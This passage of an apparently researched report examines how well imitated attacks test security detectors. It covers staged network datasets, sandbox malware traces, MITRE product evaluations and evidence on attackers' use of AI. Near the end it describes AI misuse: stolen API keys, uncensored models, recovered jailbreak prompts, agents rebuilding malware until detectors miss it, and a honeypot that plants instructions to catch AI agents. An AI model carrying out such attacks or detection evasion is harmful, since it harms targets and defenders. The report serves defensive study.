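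Hakim and colleagues also summarise a 2024 experiment by Cantone and colleagues, in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect scores to chance level on other datasets. Campos (2026) found a smaller drop in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, using two datasets from 2017 and 2018 whose makers had staged attacks with largely the same tools. A detector trained on the 2017 data caught 68% of the attacks in the 2018 data, and one trained on the 2018 data caught 40% of those from 2017. Averaging each detector's accuracy on attacks with its accuracy on harmless traffic gives 79% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

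Campos also shows that much of the lost accuracy came from errors in the data, not only from unrealistic staging. Many earlier studies split a dataset at random, which puts records of the same attack into both the training and the test data. Campos reproduced their near-perfect results on the 2017 dataset, with an F1 score of 0.997. When the test data contained only attack campaigns absent from the training data, the best score was 0.596. The same test gave 0.949 on a version of the dataset in which other researchers had corrected the labels and the reconstruction of connections, though that version also left out attacks that hadn't succeeded.

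One result in the 2018 data does suggest that the staging helped the detectors. They found many cross-site scripting attacks, which plant malicious code in web pages. Analysts normally recognise these attacks from the content of a web request, but the dataset records only features such as timing and size. Campos suspects that the detectors picked up a pattern produced by the software that staged the attacks.

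Changing only the attacks helps show whether the attacks or the harmless traffic are responsible for poor performance. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) tested detectors on harmless traffic from their own network and attacks from other networks. The detectors missed most of these attacks. One still did well on botnet attacks, which use networks of hijacked computers, with an F1 score of 82%, although its training data contained none. Many of the other attacks were also unlike anything in the training data, so the misses are evidence about new attacks as well as about poor imitations of familiar ones.

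Some evidence suggests that careful staging can work. In *ConCap*, Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) built a tool that sets up a small isolated network, carries out a chosen activity and labels the resulting traffic. They tested it on ten activities, with many variants and repetitions of some, and on data from a real smart-home network. They found its records equivalent, for detection, to those from the other environments. Reproducing one well-specified activity is a narrower task than simulating a whole organisation, which may be why it went better.

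Nearly all of these tests train a detector on data from one staged network and test it on data from another. They show that detectors learn things peculiar to a dataset, but their scores do not estimate performance on a real network. The score of a detector trained and tested on the same dataset can serve as matched-data accuracy. On UNSW-NB15, that score suggests that almost all of the drop in performance comes from the training data. But the score is probably too high, because artefacts and random splits also raise it.

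### Malware in the sandbox and on real computers

Malware research provides a much better test, because an antivirus company had recordings of programs running on its customers' computers. A behavioural malware detector judges a program by what it does when it runs, such as which files it creates and which other programs it starts. The record of one run is called a trace. Researchers usually collect traces in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious programs, but a detector on somebody's computer has to judge a program by what it does on that computer.

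For *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) obtained about a million traces of some 26,000 programs, about 900 of them malware, recorded on Windows computers in more than 100 countries in the first half of 2018. They also collected traces of roughly 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes, one Chinese and one American, and trained three published detector designs. In the usual laboratory test, where training and test traces come from the same sandbox, the best design caught 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

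The table shows how that design performed as the tests got harder, all at the same false-positive rate. The first figure is slightly below 95% because, for these results, Kaya and colleagues chose the model settings that worked best on real computers.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 93% |
| Sandbox | Sandbox, with the mix of malware families found on real computers | 63% |
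| Real computers | Real computers | 49% |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% |

The third row is the matched-data accuracy. A detector trained on real traces still misses about half of the malware, and one trained on sandbox traces misses roughly another 33 percentage points. Kaya and colleagues had only about 500 malicious programs from real computers to train on, against 46,400 from the Chinese sandbox, and the detector was still improving as they added more. The matched-data accuracy could well be higher with more data, in which case the loss from using the sandbox would be larger than 33 points.

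The 17% also overstates what a defender without real traces could achieve. Such a defender would have to choose the model settings on sandbox data, and the detector then catches only 11%.

#### Harder programs

Antivirus products first check programs against blocklists and known signatures, then analyse their code. The behavioural detector receives only the programs that these stages fail to classify, so the malware that reaches it is harder to recognise than the malware in a typical collection. Programs that belong to no known family made up 24% of the malware on real computers, compared with 5% in the sandbox test set. Adjusting the sandbox test set to match the real mix of families accounts for the drop from 93% to 63% in the table, even though the environment stays the same.

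The harmless programs in the real test set were also harder to tell apart from malware. Microsoft was their most common publisher, almost entirely because of updates to its own antivirus software. These updates make sensitive changes to a computer, much as malware does. When they were the only harmless programs in the test, the AUC of the detector trained on real traces fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The sandbox test set contained only two such files.

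This part of the loss arises because researchers tested detectors on a different selection of programs from those found in real use. It has little to do with how well the sandbox imitates a computer.

#### Too little variety

Programs behave much more uniformly in a sandbox than on people's computers. Kaya and colleagues measured how far traces of related programs differ, on a scale where 0 means nearly identical and 1 means almost nothing in common. For programs from the publisher of the Opera web browser, the average difference was 0.05 in one sandbox, 0.07 in the other and 0.69 on real computers. For the WannaCry ransomware, the corresponding figures were 0.16, 0.11 and 0.44. The gap between sandboxes and real computers was small for some malware, such as the banking trojan Emotet.

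Part of the reason is that nobody is using the computer in a sandbox. On real machines, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads a long list of files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one sandbox it downloaded files, and in the other it wrote a log file and stopped. It didn't start a game in either, so a detector trained on these traces had no examples of one of the program's two normal behaviours.

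Each sandbox also had its own artefacts, more than 100 in all. In the Chinese sandbox, 9% of programs interacted with a browser called Sogou Explorer, and all of them were malware. On real computers only 0.2% did, and none of them were malware. Kaya and colleagues think the operator had installed the browser to make the sandbox look like a Chinese user's computer, and that malware that infects other programs then infected the browser. The same sandbox contained a Chinese bank's software, probably to trigger malware that steals banking details. Such bait helps analysts study individual programs, but it adds misleading clues to a detector's training data.

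#### Short traces

Some malware checks whether it is running in a sandbox and stops early if it is. Very short sandbox traces are therefore more likely to come from malware, and a detector trained on sandbox traces gives the shortest ones higher malware scores. On real computers this malware keeps running, and short traces are no more suspicious than long ones. About a fifth of the real traces had fewer than ten actions. The sandbox-trained detector caught 15% of the malware among these, compared with 20% overall.

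Kaya and colleagues also compared malware families that probably evade the sandbox with families that probably don't. In the sandbox, the detector caught 90% of the evasive programs and 83% of the others, which fits the explanation. On real computers, it caught 20% of the evasive programs and 23% of the others, but that test included only 49 evasive programs, so the difference amounts to one or two programs.

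#### What the repairs recovered

Kaya and colleagues tried to improve the sandbox-trained detector. They first changed the mix of malware families in the training data to match the mix found on real computers, which raised the share of malware caught from 17% to 20%. They then trained the detector to treat traces of the same program from different sandboxes alike, so that it would rely less on each sandbox's quirks. This raised the share caught to 22%.

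For the detector trained on real traces, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no labels of disputed programs with a score based on how many antivirus products flagged them. They also trained the detector, again, to treat traces of the same program alike. These changes raised its result from 49% to 52%. Letting the sandbox-trained detector decline to judge unfamiliar traces didn't help much either. It set aside 68% of the real malware traces and still caught only 26% of the rest.

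Real traces improved detection far more than any of these methods. Even a few were useful. When Kaya and colleagues used less than about 30% of their real training data, a sandbox-trained detector whose last layer was adjusted on those real traces caught 3 to 5 percentage points more malware than a detector trained from scratch.

The recordings come from one company's customers in 2018, so the exact percentages may not apply to current malware or other products. Kaya and colleagues also couldn't control how the two sandboxes were set up. A sandbox with simulated users and more varied software might produce better training data, but they couldn't test this on programs from 2018, many of which no longer behave as they did then.

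### Which part of the imitation was wrong

Using the attacker's actual tool doesn't guarantee realistic training data. In the air force simulation, the attack code was mostly genuine, and the problems were with the harmless traffic, which was too regular, and the machines that sent the attacks. The malware study used real malicious programs, but the imitation environment alone cut the share caught from 49% to 17%. The detector of AI-written Wikipedia text failed in a similar way when the right model wrote its training articles from the wrong prompts.

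Real data helped in both cases, but malware traces are harder to get than ordinary traffic. Mahoney and Chan needed ordinary traffic, which anyone who runs a network can record. Kaya and colleagues needed malware traces from infected computers, and got them from a company whose software was already running on the machines of customers in more than 100 countries.

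## What do cybersecurity emulation exercises miss?

When defenders test an existing detector with poor imitations of attacks, a good detector may fail because the imitation does nothing harmful, and a weak one may pass because the imitation is easier to detect than a real attack. Antivirus researchers were already complaining about simulated viruses in the early 1990s.

### Simulated viruses

In 1995, the antivirus researcher Sarah Gordon divided virus simulators into programs for education and programs for testing. AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus companies and testers, repeats her objections to both in its 2016 guidance, *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing*. Educational simulators raised awareness but gave people a false idea of how viruses behave. This is a bigger problem now that most malware tries to stay hidden.

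The best-known simulator for testing antivirus products, which Doren Rosenthal sold for many years, relied on fragments of virus code. Products didn't all recognise a virus by the same piece of code, so one that detected the real virus could miss the fragment, contrary to what testers assumed. In an open letter in 2000, antivirus researchers argued that such tests invert the results, because a product scores better for calling a harmless file infected than for correctly ignoring it. Antivirus companies added the simulator's files to their detection lists anyway to avoid losing points, and from then on a pass showed only that a product recognised the simulator.

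Gordon thought a much simpler tool, the EICAR test file, had made simulated viruses unnecessary. The file is a string of 68 characters that most antivirus products flag by convention. It shows whether a product is running, but a product that flags it may not detect any real viruses. Many products also at first misidentified a worm called Bat/Bwg as the test file because it began with the same characters.

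Newer simulators imitate ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. WeLiveSecurity (2017), a blog run by the antivirus company ESET, describes one called RanSim that avoids doing damage by encrypting only files it has created. Many legitimate programs do the same. Ransomware is harmful because it encrypts other people's files without permission, which the simulator doesn't do. A product that judges behaviour well could therefore ignore the simulator and fail the test. ESET has an interest in dismissing tests its products might fail, but its argument depends only on what the simulator does, which anyone can check.

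### The Consumer Reports dispute

In 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports tested antivirus products on about 5,500 new variants it had created of existing viruses. Antivirus companies objected. The German news site heise.de compared them to Mercedes dealers who complain that the "elk test", in which a driver swerves sharply as if to avoid an animal, is unnecessary because there are enough real accidents to study.

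The comparison is partly justified, because attackers change their programs all the time and a product that recognises only exact copies of known malware will miss the changed versions. A test on old samples can't reveal this weakness.

The antivirus company Kaspersky replied in Securelist's *Good guys doing bad things, part 2*. It did not object to controlled tests as long as the malware existed in the same form outside the laboratory. It suggested that testers could see how products cope with new malware by using a product they had deliberately not updated. Kaspersky also worried that testers would compete to fool as many products as possible and so do some of the virus writers' work for them.

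Kaspersky's method seems better for estimating how much new malware a product will catch, because virus writers decide how the new samples differ from the old ones, whereas the result on 5,500 laboratory variants depends on how the laboratory chose to vary them. But the method needs a steady supply of real attacks, which antivirus companies have but a defender who has never caught an AI-run influence campaign does not.

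### One procedure for a whole technique

An emulation exercise carries out one procedure, such as a particular command, but testers often record the result under the name of the broader technique. Detection can vary widely between procedures for the same technique. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues analysed four rounds of MITRE's public product tests. In the 2020 round, every product recorded the technique of packing stolen data into an archive before sending it out. In the 2022 round, only 1 product in 30 did, and it raised no alarm. They conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring detection, because different procedures may require different detection abilities.

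Companies nevertheless advertise how many ATT&CK techniques their products cover. Virkud and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products as they stood in October 2022. Carbon Black's rules covered 55% of techniques, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%. Splunk and Elastic rated many of their own rules as low or medium risk, and analysts are less likely to act on those. Without them, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black doesn't give its rules risk scores.

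Low coverage isn't necessarily a fault. All three products lacked rules for the same 53 of the 191 techniques. The known ways of detecting 21 of these don't work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems other than the computers that the products monitor. A company that added rules to reach 100% coverage might well make its product worse.

The labels are also inconsistent. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that were named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost the same rule for detecting unusual use of the Windows tool nslookup, but Elastic labels this as communication with the attacker's server and Splunk as data theft. A buyer who compared the two coverage charts might think each product fills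 a gap in the other, when both detect the same thing.

MITRE doesn't defend using coverage as a score. Its guidance warns users not to treat the catalogue as a bingo card to fill in, or assume that detecting one way of carrying out a technique is enough. A MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that varied labelling might be a good thing, which is reasonable if analysts use the labels to explain an alarm. But a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure".

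### MITRE's product evaluations

MITRE has run its evaluations since 2018, mostly of endpoint detection and response products, which record what happens on an organisation's computers and raise alarms. Companies take part voluntarily. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE prepares a round. Analysts choose one or more real groups and study threat intelligence, malware samples and alerts. A red team then builds tools and a full attack on an invented organisation's network, and another team works out which traces of each step a product should detect.

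The companies install their products on that network before the attack. In the detection test, the red team carries out the whole attack with the products set to detect it but not block it. MITRE grades each step by whether the product reported nothing, only recorded the event, raised an alarm, or raised an alarm that also explained the attacker's aim or method. In the protection test, which MITRE added later, products may block the attack, and MITRE records the step where they do.

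Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test". MITRE announces beforehand which attackers it will emulate, and companies can adjust their products during the test. MITRE marks detections that came late or only after such an adjustment, but Shen and colleagues point out that it counted them in full in its summary figures. Some techniques, such as stealing passwords stored in a browser, depend heavily on the local environment, and only four products in the 2022 round detected these without extra manual work.

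Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, sees the preparation as a benefit. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that companies can improve their products before the test and again after they get the results. Customers gain if a product gets better at stopping a group that might attack them. But the score comes from a product that specialists have tuned against a known attacker, so it is closer to a best case than to what an ordinary customer should expect.

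Companies also choose how to present their results. After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the attack's 20 steps. Those steps contained 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them and recorded the other 152, but raised no alarm for 88 of those it recorded. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned after the 2024 round that companies claiming 100% are probably showing only the results that suit them, using settings unrealistic in practice, or treating the exercise as a contest. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) repeated the warning when several companies advertised 100% rates the following year.

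#### False alarms

The four rounds that Shen and colleagues studied included no count of false alarms, so a product that raised an alarm at every event would have had a perfect detection score despite being unusable.

MITRE tried to fix this in 2024 by adding much more harmless activity and recording how many alerts each product raised. According to Techzine, some companies used settings that also raised alerts for the harmless activity, which would have overwhelmed a real security team. About two-thirds of the products still detected less than half of the attack.

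The 2025 round included a test in which all the activity was harmless. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that 3 of the 11 products blocked some of it. One of the three was made by Sophos, which advertised 100% detection. Its product also raised hundreds of alerts in the detection tests, though some may not have reached the user's screen. A buyer who saw only the 100% figure would not know about those alerts.

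MITRE dropped another test from that round. In it, an attacker changed how an organisation's login systems trust one another, which proved too difficult to distinguish from an administrator's ordinary work. A better imitation might not have solved this, since real attackers who change such settings may also look like administrators. Products would probably have done badly on this test, so leaving it out made the round easier than reality.

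#### Falling participation

Techzine counts 30 participants in the evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew in 2025, saying they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. CrowdStrike did take part, but Igal Gofman, an engineering director there, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and thought they had become detached from real threats.

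Clancy accepted part of the criticism. He said that MITRE makes the test harder each year and may have gone too far in 2025, and that it had let its annual planning forum with the companies lapse. In an account for MITRE, Trifiletti is less concerned and attributes the changing numbers to the companies' own priorities.

The departures make the scores harder to interpret. The average detection rate was almost 100% in 2025, whereas most products had scored below 50% the year before. Techzine attributes the rise to weaker participants leaving, but some strong ones also left, and MITRE changed both the attackers and the test. The rise therefore doesn't show that products improved, and Clancy himself warns against comparing results from different years.

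MITRE has made changes in response. The 2025 round used a larger, more realistic network and included reconnaissance and attacks on cloud services for the first time. For the 2026 round, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) promised a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results", which may answer the complaint about adjustments during the test. At least one security company, Field Effect, has announced that it is taking part. The results do not seem to be out as of early December 2026.

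*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) describes a rival test called PIVOT, for which the British company SE Labs has had hackers impersonate known groups since July 2026. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Sophos have joined. SE Labs plans to publish results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. Their review should make the scoring easier to trust, but PIVOT, like its rival, depends on what the testers know about the groups they emulate.

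### Attacks that are too easy to notice

Caldera and Atomic Red Team are openly available, so the makers of security products can study them. A product may then recognise a tool's own files or patterns of activity without detecting the behaviour that the tool imitates, much as antivirus products came to recognise Rosenthal's simulator. A skilled attacker avoids well-known tools where possible, and may get past a product that stops all of them. A product may therefore pass such an exercise only because the imitation was easy to detect.

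MITRE partly avoids this problem by building custom tools for each evaluation. Its 2022 protection tests also suggest that attacks are much harder to block when they resemble normal activity. Of 22 products, 21 at some point blocked an attack that began with a malicious Word document that downloaded and ran further malware, but only 12 blocked one in which the attackers copied system information much as an administrator might.

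Stealth may be only part of the explanation. MITRE included the copying in a longer attack when it tested detection, but ran it as a separate two-step test for protection. Many products identify an attack by linking several events, and here they had very little to link. An exercise that runs attack steps one at a time can therefore underrate a product that would have identified the whole sequence.

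Red teams that try to stay hidden provide a harder test. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) covers two exercises by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Its red teams gained control of the whole network domain in both organisations, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the result shows how much an exercise with easily recognised tools could miss.

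### What threat reports leave out

An emulation based on threat intelligence can include only what someone has noticed and recorded, and some attackers never appear in any report. ATT&CK contains only behaviour that analysts have verified repeatedly, so it may lack the newest methods of even well-known groups. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the most common misconception about ATT&CK is that it lists every attack behaviour.

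Reports on known attacks also leave out details that an emulator needs, as MITRE found when it planned its imitation of APT3. CISA advises people who write security advisories to add technique labels, which help readers see where an action fits into an attack. But a label such as "Archive Collected Data" doesn't specify which program the red team should use or how to run it. Two teams could follow the same report faithfully, choose different procedures and get results as far apart as those in MITRE's 2020 and 2022 rounds.

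Of the 53 techniques that none of the three commercial products covered, 9 depend on which services or applications a customer uses, so a test on MITRE's invented network can't show whether an organisation with different software would detect them. MITRE can reconstruct some missing details from malware samples, but an ordinary security team usually has less information.

### Emulation by AI models

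AI models have become very good at attacking simulated networks. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A shortage of skilled people should therefore limit emulation less than it used to. A defender could have a model try twenty procedures for the same technique instead of paying a red team to try one, which would address the problem with coverage scores.

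A model succeeds on a cyber range if it reaches the goal by any route, but an emulation should follow the route a particular group would take. If the threat report leaves out half the steps, the model has to guess them, as a human red team would. A plan that runs without errors shows that the guesses were technically possible, but the real group may have done something else.

Attackers can use the same models. Simon Edwards, the head of SE Labs, cites attacks by autonomous AI agents as one reason for launching PIVOT. An emulation based on how a human group behaved a few years ago may be a poor guide to such an attack, even if every step is accurate.

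### Gaps that exercises do find

Emulation is much better at finding gaps in a defence than at showing that a defence works. If the red team runs a program and the product doesn't record it, the product won't record a real attacker running the same program in the same way, even if the rest of the emulation was crude. A missing alarm is weaker evidence of a gap, because the product may have recorded the event and correctly classified it as harmless, as with the ransomware simulator.

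MITRE's evaluations have found many attacker actions that security products failed to record. In the 2020 round, only about 40% of products recorded certain kinds of communication with the attackers' server, such as encrypted connections. AhnLab's product recorded some files that the attackers downloaded with PowerShell but missed others from the same address. It recorded 52% of the attackers' steps in that round and 76% in the next. Some of that rise may be due to a change in the attackers rather than improvement in the product, but AhnLab could see from the published results where its product had gaps.

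Exercises also reveal which systems nobody is monitoring. In 2022, 8 of the 30 products didn't support Linux, and only 9 of the 17 that took part in the Linux protection test blocked the attack. The 2025 round included computers without security software, such as a contractor's laptop, and many products missed activity on them. An organisation can check its own network for both problems without knowing much about any particular attacker.

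A realistic sequence of attacks can test assumptions that a list of rules cannot, such as the assumption that a product will react faster to an intruder's methods if it has just blocked similar ones on another computer. In MITRE's 2022 protection tests, 21 of 22 products blocked an attack on one machine, but only 16 did when the attackers then used the same tools on a different machine.

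## What is known about the AI tools attackers use?

To imitate an AI-run influence campaign, a defender has to make seven choices, from the base model to the volume of posts. AI companies have the most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, because they can read what attackers type into their models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI and Google publish similar reports. Other evidence comes from studies of criminal AI services, and from malware, leaked documents and decoy servers.

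### The range of tools

Many attackers use an ordinary commercial account. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write articles and to give real journalists' work a political slant. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to the agency, including several that published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other in September 2025. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and changed sides depending on who was paying.

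Fraudsters combine commercial tools with human labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam against young Indonesian men, very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements that led victims to an automated chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. On Telegram, human workers then joined in and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims for money. A single victim's chat history could therefore contain text produced in several ways.

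Other attackers use stolen access. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so its requests blended in with the owners' requests.

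Some of this resold access isn't what the seller claims. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different AI model and stole the customers' login details. An attacker who bought access from this group would be mistaken about which model wrote the output, so a defender could identify the wrong base model even if the attacker confessed.

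Attackers can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month, but ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to another of the user's reports, teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI found online posts that matched the campaign and did not seem to come from its own models, but it couldn't confirm what the attackers had used instead.

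Many downloadable models no longer refuse harmful requests, because people have retrained them, merged them with other models or compressed them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found such "uncensored" models in hundreds of malicious applications. It also found criminals on underground forums sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to paid services. Some of the uncensored models had over a million downloads, but that doesn't show how many people use them for crime, since people also use them to write erotic fiction.

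Criminal AI services are less varied than their names suggest. *Malla* (2024) examined 14 services and 198 smaller projects and identified only eight underlying models, which are by now several generations old. A defender may therefore learn very little from a service's brand name about which model to run. The paper also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules.

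Attackers increasingly carry out intrusions with agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a series of steps. At least two of the groups in Anthropic's report used public agent frameworks such as PentAGI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a suspected Chinese attacker who used two others, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology company. By October, such intrusions were common enough for Google to publish advice, in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), on those run with ARTEX and similar frameworks. Defenders can often run the same framework as the attacker, so this part of an intrusion is easier to imitate than the private prompts of an influence campaign.

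The output of such a system may change quickly. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. An accurate imitation of that malware would become outdated as soon as a detector trained on it began to work.

### What each source misses

A case appears in an AI company's report only if the attacker used that company's model, the company noticed, and it chose to publish. Anthropic warns that its reported cases are the "most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse. It has also analysed a broader set, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This set does not depend on which cases Anthropic chose to publish, but it still covers only misuse of its own models that its automated safeguards and investigations detected.

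The second filter probably selects for careless attackers. A few of the Cambodian scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propaganda officials hid their location from Anthropic with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are harder to catch, and may also write better prompts and edit more thoroughly.

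Even a company that catches an attacker sees only part of the operation. Anthropic loses sight of a campaign once it goes live and has to look for the results in public sources. As of May 2026, Google had not found in circulation any of the influence content made with its Gemini models. When attackers divide the work between different companies' models, each company sees only the part done with its own. One Bangladeshi operator used Claude to write image prompts, presumably for another company's model.

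Sometimes AI writes only a small part of what an operation publishes. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026), describes a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached the fifth of six levels on a scale of impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it for some forged documents and audio scripts, but much of the centre's published research appeared to be the work of local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). A detector of AI-written text would miss those employees'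 work, even if it had been built using perfect imitations of ChatGPT's writing.

Companies can fill some of the gaps in one another's knowledge. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign after OpenAI, which had seen similar activity on its own platform, passed on a tip. But when attackers run a model privately, no company receives the prompts, so outsiders have to work from the output. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* studies AI-enabled influence operations this way and finds that some rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality posts that hardly anyone engages with. Such campaigns are the easiest for outsiders to notice, so better-written ones may be missing from the record.

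Commercial reporting on hacking has a known bias of this kind. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay compared reports by security companies with those of independent research centres. The companies focused on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims and neglected threats to civil society groups, which can't afford expensive protection. AI companies don't seem to share this bias. Anthropic, for example, devotes a long section to the surveillance of dissidents and minorities. But a company that selects cases for novelty will under-report routine misuse, which may be most of what a spam filter or a social media platform has to detect.

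#### Evidence from outside the companies

Malware code sometimes shows which AI model an attacker uses and how. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap. Its code includes a fixed prompt and the model's exact name, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, so anyone with a copy can reproduce much of the procedure. The fixed prompt does not include the attacker's goal, which a separate part of the program adds.

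Leaked documents can reveal the purpose of a whole operation. In February 2023 the journalists' network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from the company S2T, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, and the user's activity closely matched the brochure. The brochure also described later stages, which involved infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into people's devices. Anthropic found no evidence of these stages, and a company may not do everything its sales documents offer.

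Some bots accidentally post a model's refusal message, which reveals that they are bots. Researchers used such posts to build Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter bots. The collection contains real attacks, but only from operators who didn't check their output.

Decoy servers (honeypots) can attract AI agents that no company monitors. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of the non-profit Palisade Research set up honeypots and planted instructions in the text that the servers sent back to attackers. An agent that passes this text to a language model may follow the instructions, while a simple script will not. The researchers also timed the replies, because a model usually answers faster than a person can type. In about three months, they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts, of which 8 seemed to come from AI agents.

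That count predates the agent frameworks of 2026, so it is a poor guide to the present. A more lasting weakness is that the method detects only agents that follow the planted instruction. AI companies train their models to resist such instructions, so a honeypot could catch fewer agents each year even while the number of agents was growing.

### Estimates of how common AI-written attacks are

Analysts often have to infer from the output alone that an attacker used AI. In May 2026 Google described a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown flaw that let intruders bypass two-factor authentication. Google doubted that the group had used Gemini but was highly confident that it had used some AI model, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. If the group had deleted the comments and the score, Google would have had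 much less evidence.

Detectors of AI-written text make the same kind of inference about millions of items, and the published estimates of AI use in email come from such methods. In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Hao and colleagues (2025), from Columbia University, the email security company Barracuda and elsewhere, estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, and 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money. *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. The figures cover different kinds of email, and "signs of AI use" may include messages that a person wrote and a model only corrected.

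The Columbia and Barracuda study treated emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written. This is a good way to measure false positives, since a detector that flags one of these emails is almost certainly wrong. Measuring the true-positive rate equally well would require real attacks known to be AI-written. The study also included only emails that Barracuda had already identified as malicious or unwanted, so it missed any AI-written attacks that got past Barracuda's filters.

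The effect on the estimate is easy to calculate. If *s* is the share of items that AI wrote, then

*s* = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, ran a detector on social media posts from January 2022 to October 2024. On Reddit, the share of posts it flagged rose from 1.31% to 2.45%. If all the flags in January 2022 were false positives and that rate never changed, the 2.45% is consistent with very different shares of AI-written posts, depending on how many of them the detector catches. AI wrote about 1.2% of the later posts if the detector catches 95% of real AI-written posts, as it might with good imitations of them, but 2.3% if it catches 50%, and 13% if it catches only 10%.

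Such estimates are circular because the detector counts only AI text that resembles the imitations used to build it. If the detector's false-positive rate has stayed constant, AI wrote at least 1.2% of the later posts, and more if the detector missed any AI text. But if people have begun to write more like language models and the false-positive rate on Reddit has risen to 2.45%, the minimum is zero.

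Trends have the same problem. On Medium, a site for longer articles, the share flagged rose from 1.77% to 37.03% over the same period. Changes in human style are unlikely to explain a rise that large, and Medium's writers may really use AI far more than Reddit's. Part of the difference could come from Reddit's short, casual posts, which give a detector less evidence. Neither site's figure measures misuse, because most people who write with AI aren't attacking anyone.

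A defender who chose a proxy model from these estimates would be reasoning in a circle. A detector trained on GPT-4 imitations would be best at finding attacks that resemble GPT-4's writing, and these would then seem to confirm that GPT-4 was the right model to imitate. Phishing research relies heavily on OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues' table of 22 ways to generate phishing text lists the models that earlier researchers used. Seventeen entries name an OpenAI model, including three that name GPT-2, from 2019. Real attackers have meanwhile used Claude, Gemini, Chinese open-weight models and uncensored variants.

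### Which guesses have evidence behind them

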